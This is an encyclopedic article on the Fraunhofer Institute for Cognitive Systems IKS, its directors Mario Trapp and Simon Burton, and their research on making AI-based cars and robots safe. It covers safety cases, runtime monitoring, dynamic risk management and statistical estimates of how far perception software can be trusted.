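# The leadership of Fraunhofer IKS: Mario Trapp, Simon Burton and the institute's research on safe AI

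## How Mario Trapp came to lead the institute, and how it was refounded

Mario Trapp is a computer scientist who directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Garching, near Munich. Simon Burton is a safety engineer who joined from the car supplier Bosch in 2020 to direct the institute's safety research. By July 2024 he held a chair at the University of York. Both work on cognitive systems, which are cars, robots, medical devices and other machines that use AI to perceive, learn or decide.

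Much AI safety work concerns the harm that large general-purpose models might do as they become more capable. The engineers at IKS start from a more ordinary problem, which is how to decide whether a car may go on the road when its camera software has learned from examples what a pedestrian looks like. That decision needs evidence, but engineers developed their usual methods for providing it for conventional software. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *New Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS*, Trapp said when the institute opened under its present name in 2019 that AI works well "most of the time", and that this is not enough where lives depend on it.

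### What a Fraunhofer institute is

IKS belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German organisation for applied research founded in 1949. In 2024 the society had 76 institutes and research units, nearly 32,000 employees and a budget of 3.6 billion euros, of which 867 million came from industry, according to the German science news service idw. Its core business is contract research, worth about 3.1 billion euros a year according to the *Jahresbericht / Annual Report 2025* of Fraunhofer IOF, a sister institute. Companies pay for less than a third of that research, and most of the rest is paid for with public money. The federal and state governments also provide base funding.

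A Fraunhofer director sets an institute's scientific and strategic course and usually holds a chair at a nearby university. In 2026, for example, Michael Sedlmair joined the management of the computer graphics institute to shape its direction and took a chair at Darmstadt, according to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Fraunhofer IGD expands its institute management team* (2026). Raoul Klingner took permanent charge of the wood research institute's strategy that year, along with a professorship in Braunschweig, after about a year and a half as acting director, as the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Raoul Klingner Is the New Director of Fraunhofer WKI in Braunschweig* (2026) announced. Such an acting period can reflect a slow appointment procedure. At another institute, ISIT, a joint committee of Fraunhofer and the local university had to choose the permanent director after a public call for applications,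 according to the trade association IVAM.

A director who wants to change what the institute studies needs the support of the companies and ministries that fund it. IKS has an advisory board, whose seven members in 2019 included managers from the car supplier Continental and from Audi Electronics Venture. Another member was Stefan Wimbauer, the official in the Bavarian economics ministry who oversees the ministry's support for Fraunhofer institutes, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe Intelligence Magazine 2019 / 2020*.

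### Safety, and how engineers argue for it

Engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk of harm to people. It differs from security, which concerns attackers, and from dependability, which also requires a system to deliver its service reliably. Trapp gives the example of a car parked in a garage, which is fairly safe but useless to anyone who needs to travel.

Functional safety is protection against hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. In a car with an automatic emergency braking system, for example, a damaged sensor cable could make the car brake hard on an empty motorway, or stop it from braking when it should. The relevant standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Engineers work out which faults could occur and how badly each could hurt someone, then add countermeasures, such as a second sensor or a check that switches the system off and warns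 the driver.

They also have to convince other people that the countermeasures are sufficient. Safety assurance means giving justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Its central document is an assurance argument, or safety case, a structured chain of claims, assumptions and evidence. For the brake, the top claim might be that the function creates no unreasonable risk on public roads. A narrower claim, that the car detects a broken cable before the fault can cause unwanted braking, would support it. The evidence would be the records of tests in which engineers cut the cable on purpose, and one assumption might be that the driver is still watching the road. A reviewer can then challenge any part of the argument, for instance by pointing out that drivers with such assistants often look away.

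This method is hard to apply to machine learning because a system can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. A neural network that detects pedestrians can fail to recognise a person in disguise or in an unusual pose, even though the cable is intact and the program runs exactly as its developers built it. Fraunhofer IKS gave this example in its magazine, along with that of a network trained only on images of dogs and cats, which will probably classify a jaguar as a pet cat with great confidence. Such errors come from differences between the training data and the world, and nobody can list in advance everything the data left out.

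The network's own confidence score is a poor guide here. Many models attach a value between 0 and 1 to each output, but this value is not the probability that the output is correct, and powerful networks tend to produce high values even when they are wrong. An engineer therefore cannot rely on these scores to show that the car recognises pedestrians well enough. It is also hard to define "well enough". In 2019 the institute still considered when an autonomous system is safe to be one of the fundamental unanswered questions.

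### Trapp's route to Munich

Trapp's background was in software engineering. He received his doctorate from the technical university in Kaiserslautern in 2005 and that year joined Fraunhofer IESE, the society's institute for experimental software engineering in the same city, as head of a department for safety-critical software. From 2009 to 2017 he ran its Embedded Systems division, which dealt with computers built into other machines. In 2016 he completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at the university in Kaiserslautern, where he also taught as an adjunct professor. These dates come from his Fraunhofer IKS profile, *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp*.

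His next post was at Fraunhofer ESK, the Munich institute for embedded systems and communication technology. In late 2017, ESK had already set up a joint laboratory with IESE, called ENARIS, under Trapp and Peter Liggesmeyer. Liggesmeyer explained in ESK's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2016 / 2017*, that IESE knew how to analyse and demonstrate safety, while ESK built concrete system architectures, including ones that shed functions step by step after a fault instead of failing all at once. ESK's management presented Trapp's arrival as a further step in this cooperation.

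Trapp became acting executive director on 1 January 2018 and permanent director on 1 May 2019. His predecessor, Rudi Knorr, held a chair in communication systems at Augsburg. The 2016/2017 report still listed Knorr as institute director, so the handover seems to have been gradual.

In an interview about ENARIS in the same report, Trapp argued that researchers too often reduced autonomous systems to a question of AI, when the difficulty lay in the system as a whole. He said that AI quickly became unpredictable in many situations and that the safety standards of the time explicitly prohibited it in safety-critical applications. He therefore argued that the architecture around the AI had to guarantee safety even when the AI made mistakes. He held this view before the institute was renamed or received its new funding, and he later built his research programme on it.

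On 1 June 2022 Trapp became a full professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he holds the Chair of Engineering Resilient Cognitive Systems. He also sits on the Bavarian government's AI council and on an expert panel on AI and data science at the state's economics ministry, one of the institute's main funders.

### From ESK to IKS

ESK had worked largely on communication technology. Its business units in 2015 were automotive, telecommunication, energy and industrial communication, according to Fraunhofer ESK's *Annual Report 2015*. In projects over the next two years, one team developed a radio system for factories that detects interference and switches to a better channel, with delays of a few milliseconds. Another cut the delay of messages between road vehicles to below 20 milliseconds, at a time when mobile networks mostly took more than 100. A third worked on remote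 diagnosis for farm machinery in fields with poor reception.

Some of ESK's work was closer to Trapp's own. In a European project, its researchers had designed vehicle software that rearranges itself after a fault and keeps control of the car. The institute was also applying its experience with safety-critical systems to AI methods such as convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition. It is hard to tell whether the AI work began before Trapp came, because the annual report on 2016 and 2017 appeared after he had taken over.

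The wider change of direction is easier to date, because Fraunhofer ESK announced in that report that, under Trapp's leadership, it would turn its research towards autonomous systems and the connections between them. The announcement came well over a year before the institute took its new name, and is good evidence that the new direction came with the new director. The idea may not have been his alone, since Fraunhofer had picked a specialist in safety-critical software to run an institute known for communication systems, and presumably wanted such a change.

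On 1 December 2019 ESK became IKS. According to Fraunhofer's *Reliability of complex intelligent systems*, the institute moved its focus from classical communication technology to complex intelligent systems and their reliability. Trapp said the work was no longer about an individual AI but about "comprehensive cognitive systems", far removed from classical feedback control and from the idea of a thinking machine with simple inputs and outputs. He said this change was so fundamental that the new institute was the logical consequence. Its programme was called "safe intelligence".

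The new institute kept much of ESK. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Annual Report 2018 / 2019*, the management named software architecture, quality assurance and communication mechanisms as expertise to keep and extend, and proposed adding AI. Trapp gave the practical reason in an interview, saying that a cognitive system is still a complex software system and that ESK's people knew how to build flexible and highly connected ones. Communication technology became less prominent as a subject in its own right. The 2019 announcements concentrated on cars and on Industry 4.0, the German term for networked and automated manufacturing, and telecommunication and energy dropped out of the list of main fields.

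The institute's research changed more slowly than its name. Most of the publications that Fraunhofer IKS selected for that annual report still dealt with radio, vehicle networks and industrial control. The exceptions included a 2019 paper by Maximilian Henne, Adrian Schwaiger and Gereon Weiß on uncertainty in AI-based perception, and Trapp's papers with Weiß on managing safety while a system is running. Weiß had been at ESK before Trapp came, so some of the new research relied on existing staff.

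As part of the refounding, Sabine Sickinger, the institute's head of organisational strategy and administration, wanted to replace conventional hierarchical departments with programmes and projects, where the person leading the research did not have to be the researchers' line manager.

### Money, professorships and a building

The new institute was also part of Bavarian industrial policy. At the opening ceremony in December 2019, the minister-president, Markus Söder, said the High-Tech Agenda, the state government's programme for research and technology, would create 100 AI chairs in Bavaria, as many as the federal government planned for all of Germany. IKS was to be a central part of a state network for "Artificial Machine Intelligence", which linked the two large Munich universities with institutions in Erlangen, Würzburg, Augsburg, Bayreuth, Ingolstadt and Amberg-Weiden. The network was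 meant to connect basic and applied research.

Its first topics were resilient cognitive systems, resilient AI and AI for autonomous systems. Two years earlier, Trapp and Liggesmeyer had chosen "resilient intelligence" as their laboratory's theme. The overlap suggests that Trapp's ideas somewhat influenced the state's plans, although engineers also commonly used the word "resilient".

The Bavarian Ministry of Economic Affairs committed 20 million euros and expected another 20 million from the federal government, according to its announcement *Bayerns Wirtschaftsminister eröffnet neues Fraunhofer-Institut* (2019). ESK's whole budget in 2018 was about 5.8 million euros, including 1.4 million from industry contracts, so the combined 40 million equalled almost seven years of spending. By March 2024 the ministry put its own investment in the building and the development of the institute at about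 60 million euros, in *Grundsteinlegung für neues Fraunhofer Institut in Garching* (2024). That is three times the state's original figure, though the two announcements may not cover the same costs.

The plan included six joint professorships, four at TUM and two at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, Munich's other large university. One of the TUM posts was for the institute's director, and Trapp was appointed to it in 2022.

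Fraunhofer and the ministry had expected to finish the institute's building, on the Garching research campus next to TUM, in 2024. Söder attended the groundbreaking on 5 October 2022, but construction started only on 17 April 2023, after the permit had arrived. The foundation stone was laid on 13 March 2024. The staff moved in on 4 May 2026, according to Fraunhofer IKS. The federal research minister, Dorothee Bär, attended the official opening on 13 October 2026, where Trapp said that the institute sets standards worldwide from Garching (Fraunhofer IKS, 2026).

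The most ambitious part of the plan was staff growth. On 31 August 2019 ESK had 55 employees, 37 of them in research and technical work. In the German edition of the annual report, *Jahresbericht 2018 / 2019*, Fraunhofer IKS's management planned to spend one year laying foundations and five more growing to 200 people. The institute's magazine gave a similar target of about 195 full-time employees and 60 research assistants by 2025. It is unclear how close IKS has come to that size, or how large its annual budget now is.

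## Mario Trapp's research programme

Trapp's research programme is based on the view, which he already held at ESK, that engineers have to make the whole system safe, not just the AI inside it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the institute's blog, he described safe machine learning as technically infeasible at the time. He argued that making cars and robots safe was therefore more a task for safety engineering than for AI research.

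His reason is the large gap between good AI and safe AI. Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. Society decides how much risk is acceptable, and Trapp holds that a new technology must not increase the risk people already face. A self-driving car therefore has to make traffic less dangerous for everyone on the road, including pedestrians who never chose to take part. He wrote that even excellent accuracy in machine learning falls short of that standard by many orders of magnitude. For example, a pedestrian detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time still gets one image in a thousand wrong, which at 30 images a second is, on average, a mistake about every half minute.

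A manufacturer could lower the risk by making the car stop whenever there is any doubt, but the car would then be safe but useless, like one left in the garage. The institute looks for ways to keep the benefits of AI without giving up safety or dependability, and calls this work "safe intelligence".

### The four levels

Trapp divided this work into four levels in *We have to maintain a view of the overall safety concept*, an interview with Hengl for the same blog. The first concerns the AI itself, which should be robust and explainable. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe Intelligence Magazine* described the goal as turning a black box into at least a "greybox", whose quality engineers can evaluate. Trapp gave an example from traffic sign recognition in *Resilience Revisited*, a talk from September 2025. Instead of training a network to output "speed limit 20" in one step, the engineers have it recognise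 the round shape, the red border, the white centre and each digit separately. If it confuses 20 with 120, they can see that it got the digit 1 wrong and work on that. For the octagonal shape of a stop sign, they pair a learned detector with a classical computer vision detector.

At the second level, monitoring, conventional software checks the AI's output, and the AI may control the machine only if the output passes. The institute tested a version of this with the Japanese company Hitachi on a simulated robot arm, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*. The arm had learned by trial and error to move a workpiece to a goal without hitting a worker who entered its workspace. The team surrounded the learned controller with a set of protective checks called an AI Safety Envelope and evaluated 10,000 test scenarios. Each check raised the share of scenarios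 that ended safely, and combining them raised it further. However, the envelope sometimes intervened when the arm would have finished safely on its own. The institute considered the lost productivity acceptable. It published no rates with this account, and the simulated task was simple.

Such unnecessary interventions are a general problem with monitoring, because a monitor lenient enough to avoid them misses errors. Fraunhofer IKS therefore recommended combining the monitor with what engineers learn about the AI at the first level.

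Trapp did not expect this to be enough. Safety engineers normally design for the worst case, but he argued that doing so would make any product that used AI unaffordable, because AI will always make more errors than conventional software. At the third level, the system therefore assesses the risk of its current situation while running and adapts its safety measures to that risk.

The fourth level, continuous safety management, extends over the product's life. A company first releases a system with a limited range of functions, then uses data from the field to extend that range through short update cycles. In his essay, Trapp argued that this was necessary because engineers usually need decades to agree on how to assure a new technology, and they cannot gain the knowledge they need for machine learning without having some systems in use. He therefore proposed a separate safety case for each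 product, with many restrictions at first. Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* reports that the institute tried out field monitoring in a later project on a driving function for construction zones, although with synthetic field data.

"Predictive assurance", which Trapp presented in the 2025 talk, develops this fourth level. Engineers draft the safety argument for a future release before they have all the evidence for it. Where evidence is missing, they specify a software component to supply it, which Trapp calls an evidence oracle. They install this component in the current release in shadow mode, so that it runs in cars already on the road without influencing how they drive. The data it collects then fill the gap in the argument. For example, a manufacturer might want its next release to drive through roadworks at night but have no proof that the camera software recognises reflective barriers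 in rain. Cars already in use could record how often it does.

Shadow mode is attractive because it is fast. Trapp put the car industry's update cycle at 10 to 14 days, which leaves little time to collect new evidence after the software is finished. However, shadow mode can show only what a new function would have done, not how other drivers would have reacted to it.

The institute's magazine presented the four levels from the interview as the "four plus one safety architecture", adding a fifth level that runs across the others and consists of methods for safety analysis and quality assurance. Engineers could often reuse a general safety architecture for older systems, but the institute considered this too costly for cognitive systems, where engineers have to tailor the architecture to each product. This is only practical if they can quickly work out what might go wrong and which safeguards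 they need.

### Resilience

Trapp has developed the third level, which he calls resilience, the furthest. He defines it as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts" and explained it in a four-part series on the institute's blog between September 2022 and January 2023.

*The story of resilience, Part 1* (Fraunhofer IKS, 2022) traces the idea of resilience to ecology. An ant colony that moves to a new habitat survives by changing its behaviour, since its old habits may no longer work there. The computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie brought the term into software research in 2008, when he defined resilience as the persistence of dependability despite change, including unforeseen change. Trapp distinguishes resilience from robustness. A robust system keeps doing the same thing under harder conditions, while a resilient one changes its behaviour when the old behaviour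 would no longer achieve its goals.

In Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 2* (2022), Trapp argued that rules for individual situations, such as slowing down beside parked trucks because someone might step out, can never cover the variety of real traffic. A better method is to calculate all permitted adaptations during development, so that engineers can verify each one in advance. But this also requires them to simplify the world, and in complex surroundings they would have to simplify it so much that the system became less useful. He therefore wanted to move part of the analysis into operation, where the system has to analyse only its current situation and can use measured values instead of worst-case assumptions.

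Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 3* (2022) describes how to build a resilient system. One part does the actual work, such as driving, and another manages it. The managing part repeatedly monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether a change would help, plans the change and carries it out. For safety-relevant systems, Trapp recommends limiting the managing part to modes that engineers have defined beforehand. A car might have several algorithms for planning its path, each with its own maximum speed and minimum distance. The engineers define which combinations are valid under which conditions, and the managing part picks the most useful valid one.

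In Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023), Trapp asked how much of the safety engineering a machine should take over. In the least ambitious design, the machine only switches components. For example, if a sensor that measures how fast a car is turning loses its calibration in a cold valley, the car can replace the reading with an estimate and adjust the functions that depend on it. A more ambitious design also changes the safety requirements. A small driverless bus may have to stop whenever pedestrians come too close, but in a crowd this rule would keep it from ever moving again. Once stopped, the bus could switch to a different safety concept, edging forward while it monitors whether people are paying attention and making way.

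Trapp leaves it to engineers to decide how much risk is acceptable. The system may calculate the probability of a collision, but engineers must decide beforehand that following the calculation is safe enough. He wrote that no existing approach went further, and that he was glad of it.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of these ideas are older than the institute. The loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution comes from a 2003 article by Kephart and Chess on computers that manage themselves. Trapp had worked on the safety of such systems at IESE. While there, he and Schneider wrote *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems* (2014), which surveyed ways of letting a system use engineering models of itself during operation. They noted that a suitable method of safety assurance was still missing.

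Weiß, Schleiß and colleagues (2018) proposed a more concrete design in *Towards integrating undependable self-adaptive systems in safety-critical environments*. The team came from ESK and IESE and included Trapp and Daniel Schneider of IESE. Self-driving software needs powerful parallel computers, but the available platforms came from consumer electronics and lacked the necessary safety mechanisms. The researchers suggested putting a "self-adaptation envelope" around the undependable part so that a dependable system could still use it. In a case study of autonomous driving, they showed that the envelope could handle potential failures of AUTOSAR Adaptive, a standard software platform for car computers. The AI Safety Envelope that the institute later built for Hitachi's robot arm applies the same principle to a learned controller.

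IESE also continued this research after Trapp left. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes more than ten years of work on conditional safety certificates, which state what a machine can guarantee under which conditions. One example is a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer cannot know which tractor a farmer will use, so the machines exchange their guarantees when connected, and the baler can set a maximum speed based on them. Dynamic risk management is therefore the work of both institutes, even though it became central to Trapp's programme at IKS.

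### Dynamic risk management in practice

The established method for cars rates a hazard by how often the situation occurs, how well people can still avoid harm, and how severe the harm would be. The rating, on a scale from A to D, determines how strictly engineers must guard against the fault. In his 2025 talk, Trapp used the example of a cruise control that accelerates on its own. This fault is rated C when the car is stopping at a pedestrian crossing, but only B on a motorway. A conventional design has to meet level C everywhere. With dynamic risk management, a car that can establish that it is on a motorway could apply the less strict level B there.

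The same reasoning applies to speed and distance. Some self-driving cars calculate the distance they must keep using a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which includes a fixed value for how hard a car can brake. Trapp compares the rules to the light barriers that stop a factory machine when someone reaches in, and argues that the braking value should differ between dry roads, wet roads and snow.

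A hypothetical example illustrates how much faster a car could safely drive if it measured road conditions. Suppose it has 20 m of free road ahead and needs 0.5 s to react. At speed *v* and braking deceleration *a*, it needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If the engineers assume weak braking of 4 m/s² to be safe on wet roads, the car may drive at about 39 km/h. If the car measures that the road is dry and that it can brake at 8 m/s², it may drive at about 52 km/h and still stop within 20 m.

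### The LOPAAS project

From 2021 to 2024, IKS, IESE and the University of York worked on dynamic risk management for autonomous vehicles in the LOPAAS project (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems). Fraunhofer provided 3 million euros over three years, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* (2021). Passengers in car manufacturers' pilot studies had found autonomous vehicles slow and hesitant, and the partners wanted to let the vehicles drive faster without making them less safe. IESE contributed dynamic risk management, IKS worked on recognising situations with AI and monitoring the uncertainty involved, and York contributed its experience with safety cases.

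According to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), the researchers developed safety concepts for robotaxis and for motorway autopilots in private cars. They used causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how factors influence one another, with a probability attached to each link. A vehicle can use such a network to weigh several risks at once, such as a pedestrian appearing on the left and a cyclist on the right, a combination that worst-case calculations handle badly.

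The most practical application was a warehouse project with Hitachi. A conventional driverless forklift has to be designed for the possibility that a nearby worker could step into its path at any time. The new method estimates how likely this is from the worker's current task and how people have previously moved at that spot, which helps the forklift determine more accurately whether it needs to brake. Rasmus Adler of IESE, who managed LOPAAS, said in 2023 that the approach worked "very well" in simple environments like warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it in its forklifts. The version for road traffic still needed work.

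When the project ended in June 2024, Fraunhofer IESE (2024) reported that the project's results had gone into several technical standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and DIN SPEC 92005, on measuring the uncertainty of AI. This is good evidence that other engineers found the ideas useful, but weaker evidence that they work on the road, because neither the 2023 report nor the closing announcement gave figures for how much faster the vehicles could drive or how often they misjudged a risk.

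### The objection from fallible perception

A weakness of dynamic risk management is that a car often needs AI to recognise its situation, and the safety architecture exists because AI makes mistakes. Suppose the car in the braking example wrongly classifies a wet road as dry. It drives at 52 km/h, a speed chosen for braking at 8 m/s², but achieves only 4 m/s². It then needs about 33 m to stop, and would hit an obstacle 20 m away at more than 35 km/h. A car driving at a speed chosen for the worst case would have stopped in time.

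Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between uncertain perception and risk estimates still needs research. Their first approach is to measure the uncertainty and count it as risk. If the car could only be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² or more, for instance, it would drive at about 46 km/h. This helps when the AI's output is uncertain, but the measured uncertainty is often so high that the system would react too frequently. The researchers try to reduce it by combining estimates from several moments. The method also offers little protection when the AI is wrong but its measured uncertainty is low.

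In his series, Trapp argues instead that a risk model can use simpler concepts than the AI does. An object detector might fail to recognise a camel if its training data contained none, but the risk model only has to represent the camel as a solid obstacle in the car's path. If the system detects a situation that it cannot interpret at all, it should respond safely, with an emergency stop if necessary, and report the case to its engineers. This approach still requires the sensors to detect the obstacle and the system to detect when it cannot interpret a situation.

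Both institutes rely on a simple final safeguard that engineers can check with conventional methods. In his 2025 talk, Trapp called it a "safety player", whose only task is to prevent harm. A "counter-player" may use AI and cloud data to predict what other road users will do, and aims to drive so that the safety player never has to intervene. It receives a value from 0 to 1 that indicates how close the safety player is to intervening. If the counter-player predicts wrongly, the safety player should still prevent an accident.

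Trapp argued that this separation would also let cars drive less cautiously. Current safety monitors often assume gentle braking that is comfortable for passengers. A safety player could brake as hard as physically possible, which in his example shortened the braking distance from 24.1 m to 9.6 m. The figures fit a car braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² and 10 m/s² respectively.

A car can brake that hard only on a dry road, so the safety player still needs information about the road surface. If it is designed to treat every road as wet, much of the gain disappears, and if it relies on an estimate, that estimate becomes critical to safety. Trapp's design therefore reduces the number of things the car must perceive correctly, but they still include its distance from an obstacle and the grip of its tyres. Schneider and colleagues think that engineers can assess a machine's own capabilities with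 largely conventional methods, whereas predicting risk may require AI. On that view, it should be easier to show that a car correctly estimates its braking ability than that it correctly predicts a pedestrian's movements.

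## Simon Burton's safety research at the institute and his move to York

Trapp's architectures reduce the number of things a machine has to perceive correctly, but someone still has to show that it perceives the remaining ones reliably enough. This was Simon Burton's main subject at IKS, whose leadership he joined in September 2020.

### From York to Bosch and IKS

Burton studied computer science at York and worked as a telecommunications software developer before returning for a doctorate, which he completed in 2001. His thesis was about generating tests automatically from graphical specifications, according to AcademicJobs' profile *Simon Burton*. Such a method needs a precise specification, but much of his later work concerns functions that nobody can specify precisely.

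He then spent two decades mainly in the car industry, including at DaimlerChrysler and Bosch. His last post there was Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at Bosch, where he worked on strategies for making automated driving safe, according to his Fraunhofer IKS biography. He was also a visiting professor at York from 2019 and became a fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a York research programme on the safety of autonomous systems. In the University of York's *Shaping the problems that need solving*, he said that John McDermid, the computer scientist who directed the programme, had suggested the fellowship, and that the two shared "a common world view".

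IKS introduced Burton as Division Director for Safety, and in 2021 and 2022 he signed as Research Division Director. By January 2023 he was a scientific director, usually with the title Scientific Director Safety Assurance. It is unclear whether his duties changed with his title.

In Fraunhofer IKS's *Interview with Simon Burton*, given soon after he arrived, Burton said he had moved from industry because he had always had a great affinity for research and found it motivating to bring structure to important problems. He also thought his experience of founding organisations that went on to grow would help the young institute. Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023) adds that he wanted more time to manage research projects.

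### Why learned functions are hard to assure

In the arrival interview, Burton gave three reasons why machine learning is difficult for safety engineers. Engineers use it for tasks they cannot specify in detail, such as recognising objects in complex traffic. Its calculations are so hard to follow that people cannot check whether the system reached its answer in the right way. Its answers are also uncertain. For example, it might identify an object as a human "with 80 percent confidence".

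Burton and his colleagues call the first of these problems the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have written down. An engineer building a system to "detect pedestrians", for example, has to decide whether that includes a person on a scooter or someone half hidden behind a mattress they are carrying. With machine learning, many of these decisions are implicit in the training images.

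Burton's work relies on ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". Unlike ISO 26262, it covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for its task. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose a weakness in the function. They can protect against the conditions they know, but they also have to argue that few dangerous unknown ones remain.

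One technique IKS used was uncertainty quantification, which means calculating how much confidence to place in an AI function's output. If the result shows that the output is unreliable, the rest of the system can slow down or use another sensor.

The calculation can also combine sources. Suppose a camera puts an obstacle at 20 m with a standard error of 2 m, and a radar puts it at 22 m with a standard error of 1 m. If the errors are independent, engineers can weight each value by the inverse of its squared error. The combined estimate is 21.6 m with a standard error of about 0.9 m, which is more precise than either sensor alone, so the car no longer has to plan for the worst reading.

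In *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (2022), a talk to systems engineers, Burton said that this works only for uncertainty that engineers can express as a probability. Sometimes they can describe what might happen but not how likely it is. In other cases, the system cannot detect that it is missing something. If neither sensor registers the obstacle, for instance, there are no values to combine, and someone outside the system has to discover the problem.

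### From a safety requirement to evidence

Burton's answer to the question of how to argue for safety under these conditions starts with a "safety contract", which he and four colleagues proposed in 2019, before he joined IKS. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, developed it further with money from Fraunhofer's internal research programmes. Benjamin Herd was a researcher at IKS. The contract is:

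For every input *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *M* is the learned model, *A* is the set of assumptions about its surroundings, and *G* is the set of guarantees its output must meet. For a pedestrian detector, *A* might be a clean camera and daylight, and *G* might be that the model marks every pedestrian within 50 m. No realistic model will always satisfy this, so engineers require the probability of meeting *G* when *A* holds to be no lower than an agreed acceptance criterion. This probability has to reflect how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

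Nobody can measure the real success rate directly, because nobody knows exactly how often every situation occurs. Engineers test a limited sample and estimate the rate from the result. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance uncertainty" for not knowing how far the estimate is from the real rate.

This gap can be large. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses nobody in 3,000 independent test images. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3000. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001, so engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.1 percent.

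That holds only if the images represent real use. If they all show daylight, but a tenth of real driving happens at night, when the detector misses 5 percent of pedestrians, the overall miss rate is at least 0.5 percent, five times the supposed limit. The images also have to be independent. At 30 images a second, 3,000 consecutive video frames cover only 100 seconds of driving and may show the same few people.

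Testing alone also becomes impractical for very rare failures. Regulators have discussed a target for automated driving of at most one hazardous event in 10 million hours. By the same calculation, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without such an event, or more than three years of nonstop driving by 1,000 cars. Any change to the software could make some of that evidence out of date.

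Burton and Herd therefore combine test results with other evidence in an assurance argument. Its main claims are that the safety requirements are complete, the data are suitable, the design can do the job, the tests show good enough performance, and the operator will detect and correct problems that appear later. For each claim, engineers ask whether its assumptions are right, whether they can trust the evidence, and whether it supports the claim.

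In their pedestrian example, the first claim is weak because nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. To address this, engineers can change the requirement so that the car detects all obstacles, human or not, the same simplification Trapp used for the unfamiliar camel. They can also restrict where the car drives or collect more observations from the field.

A safeguard that detects unfamiliar inputs raises similar doubts. To test it, engineers need to define "unfamiliar" and find examples, which are rare by nature. Even if it works, they have to show that unfamiliar inputs cause a large share of the dangerous errors.

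Burton and Herd concluded that a convincing argument may be possible if either the task or the system is well understood. An opaque neural network might be acceptable for a simple, well-defined task, as might a system with predictable behaviour in a complicated environment. They wrote that a convincing argument "is not conceivable based on current methods and technologies" where the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. A camera network for unrestricted city driving seems to belong in this last group. They reached their conclusions by analysis, without comparing real systems, and had no scale for measuring task complexity.

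### How far to trust a test score

Machine learning researchers had developed many ways of scoring a model, but Burton argued in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) that it was unclear whether these scores together could show that a model was acceptably safe. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024), Herd and Burton tried to calculate how much evidence of safety a single score provides.

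They trained a neural network on a public collection of German traffic signs and tested how well it recognised signs for construction sites. In their scenario, a self-driving car on the motorway has to hand control back to the driver when it sees one, so missing a sign could be dangerous. The network found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98 percent.

They used Subjective Logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs, to express their confidence in this figure. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, these are *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). For the traffic signs they are 0.975, 0.021 and 0.004. If the network had found 47 of 48 signs, its recall would still have been 98 percent, but the uncertainty would have been 0.04, about ten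 times as high.

Herd and Burton then reduced their belief in the score in steps, to account for the network's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its actual results) and for how many of the relevant driving conditions the data covered. At each step, they multiplied the belief in the score by the belief in the new factor and counted the loss as uncertainty. They took the lower end of the range that contains the true recall with 95 percent probability as a cautious estimate.

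| What the estimate takes into account | Cautious estimate of recall |
|---|---|
| Measured score only | 98% |
| Number of test images | 95.6% |
| Calibration as well | 94% |
| Data covering 99% of conditions (assumed) | 91% |
| Data covering 90% of conditions (assumed) | 70% |

Data coverage makes the largest difference but is hard to achieve. The paper's sample list has only seven conditions, including time of day, road surface and rain, but these can occur in 960 combinations, and the test set contained only half that many construction signs. Engineers can make the task manageable by covering only smaller combinations, such as every pair of conditions, but they may then miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions are present together.

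The calibration step is more questionable because it may count the same problem twice. The 10 missed signs already include any errors that poor calibration caused, and this step reduces the score for them again. Herd and Burton acknowledged that their results express "subjective trust" and that experiments would have to show how well this matches the real statistical uncertainty.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton applied the method to the whole safety contract in a second paper, *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (2024). They again trained a network on the traffic signs and measured a recall of 98 percent, but this time asked what would happen if the camera or the weather did not match the assumptions. They judged the assumptions "very likely true", translated this into an expected value of 91 percent, and supposed that they knew nothing about how the system would behave if the assumptions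 were false. Multiplying 0.91 by 0.98 gives about 0.89, so evidence supports the guarantee in only about 89 percent of cases. The cautious estimate for the overall claim was about 90 percent. In this example, the engineers would gain more by adding a safeguard for bad conditions than by improving the network's score.

The figure for the assumptions came from expert judgement, so the result looks more precise than it is. The calculation is still useful because it shows reviewers which judgement matters most.

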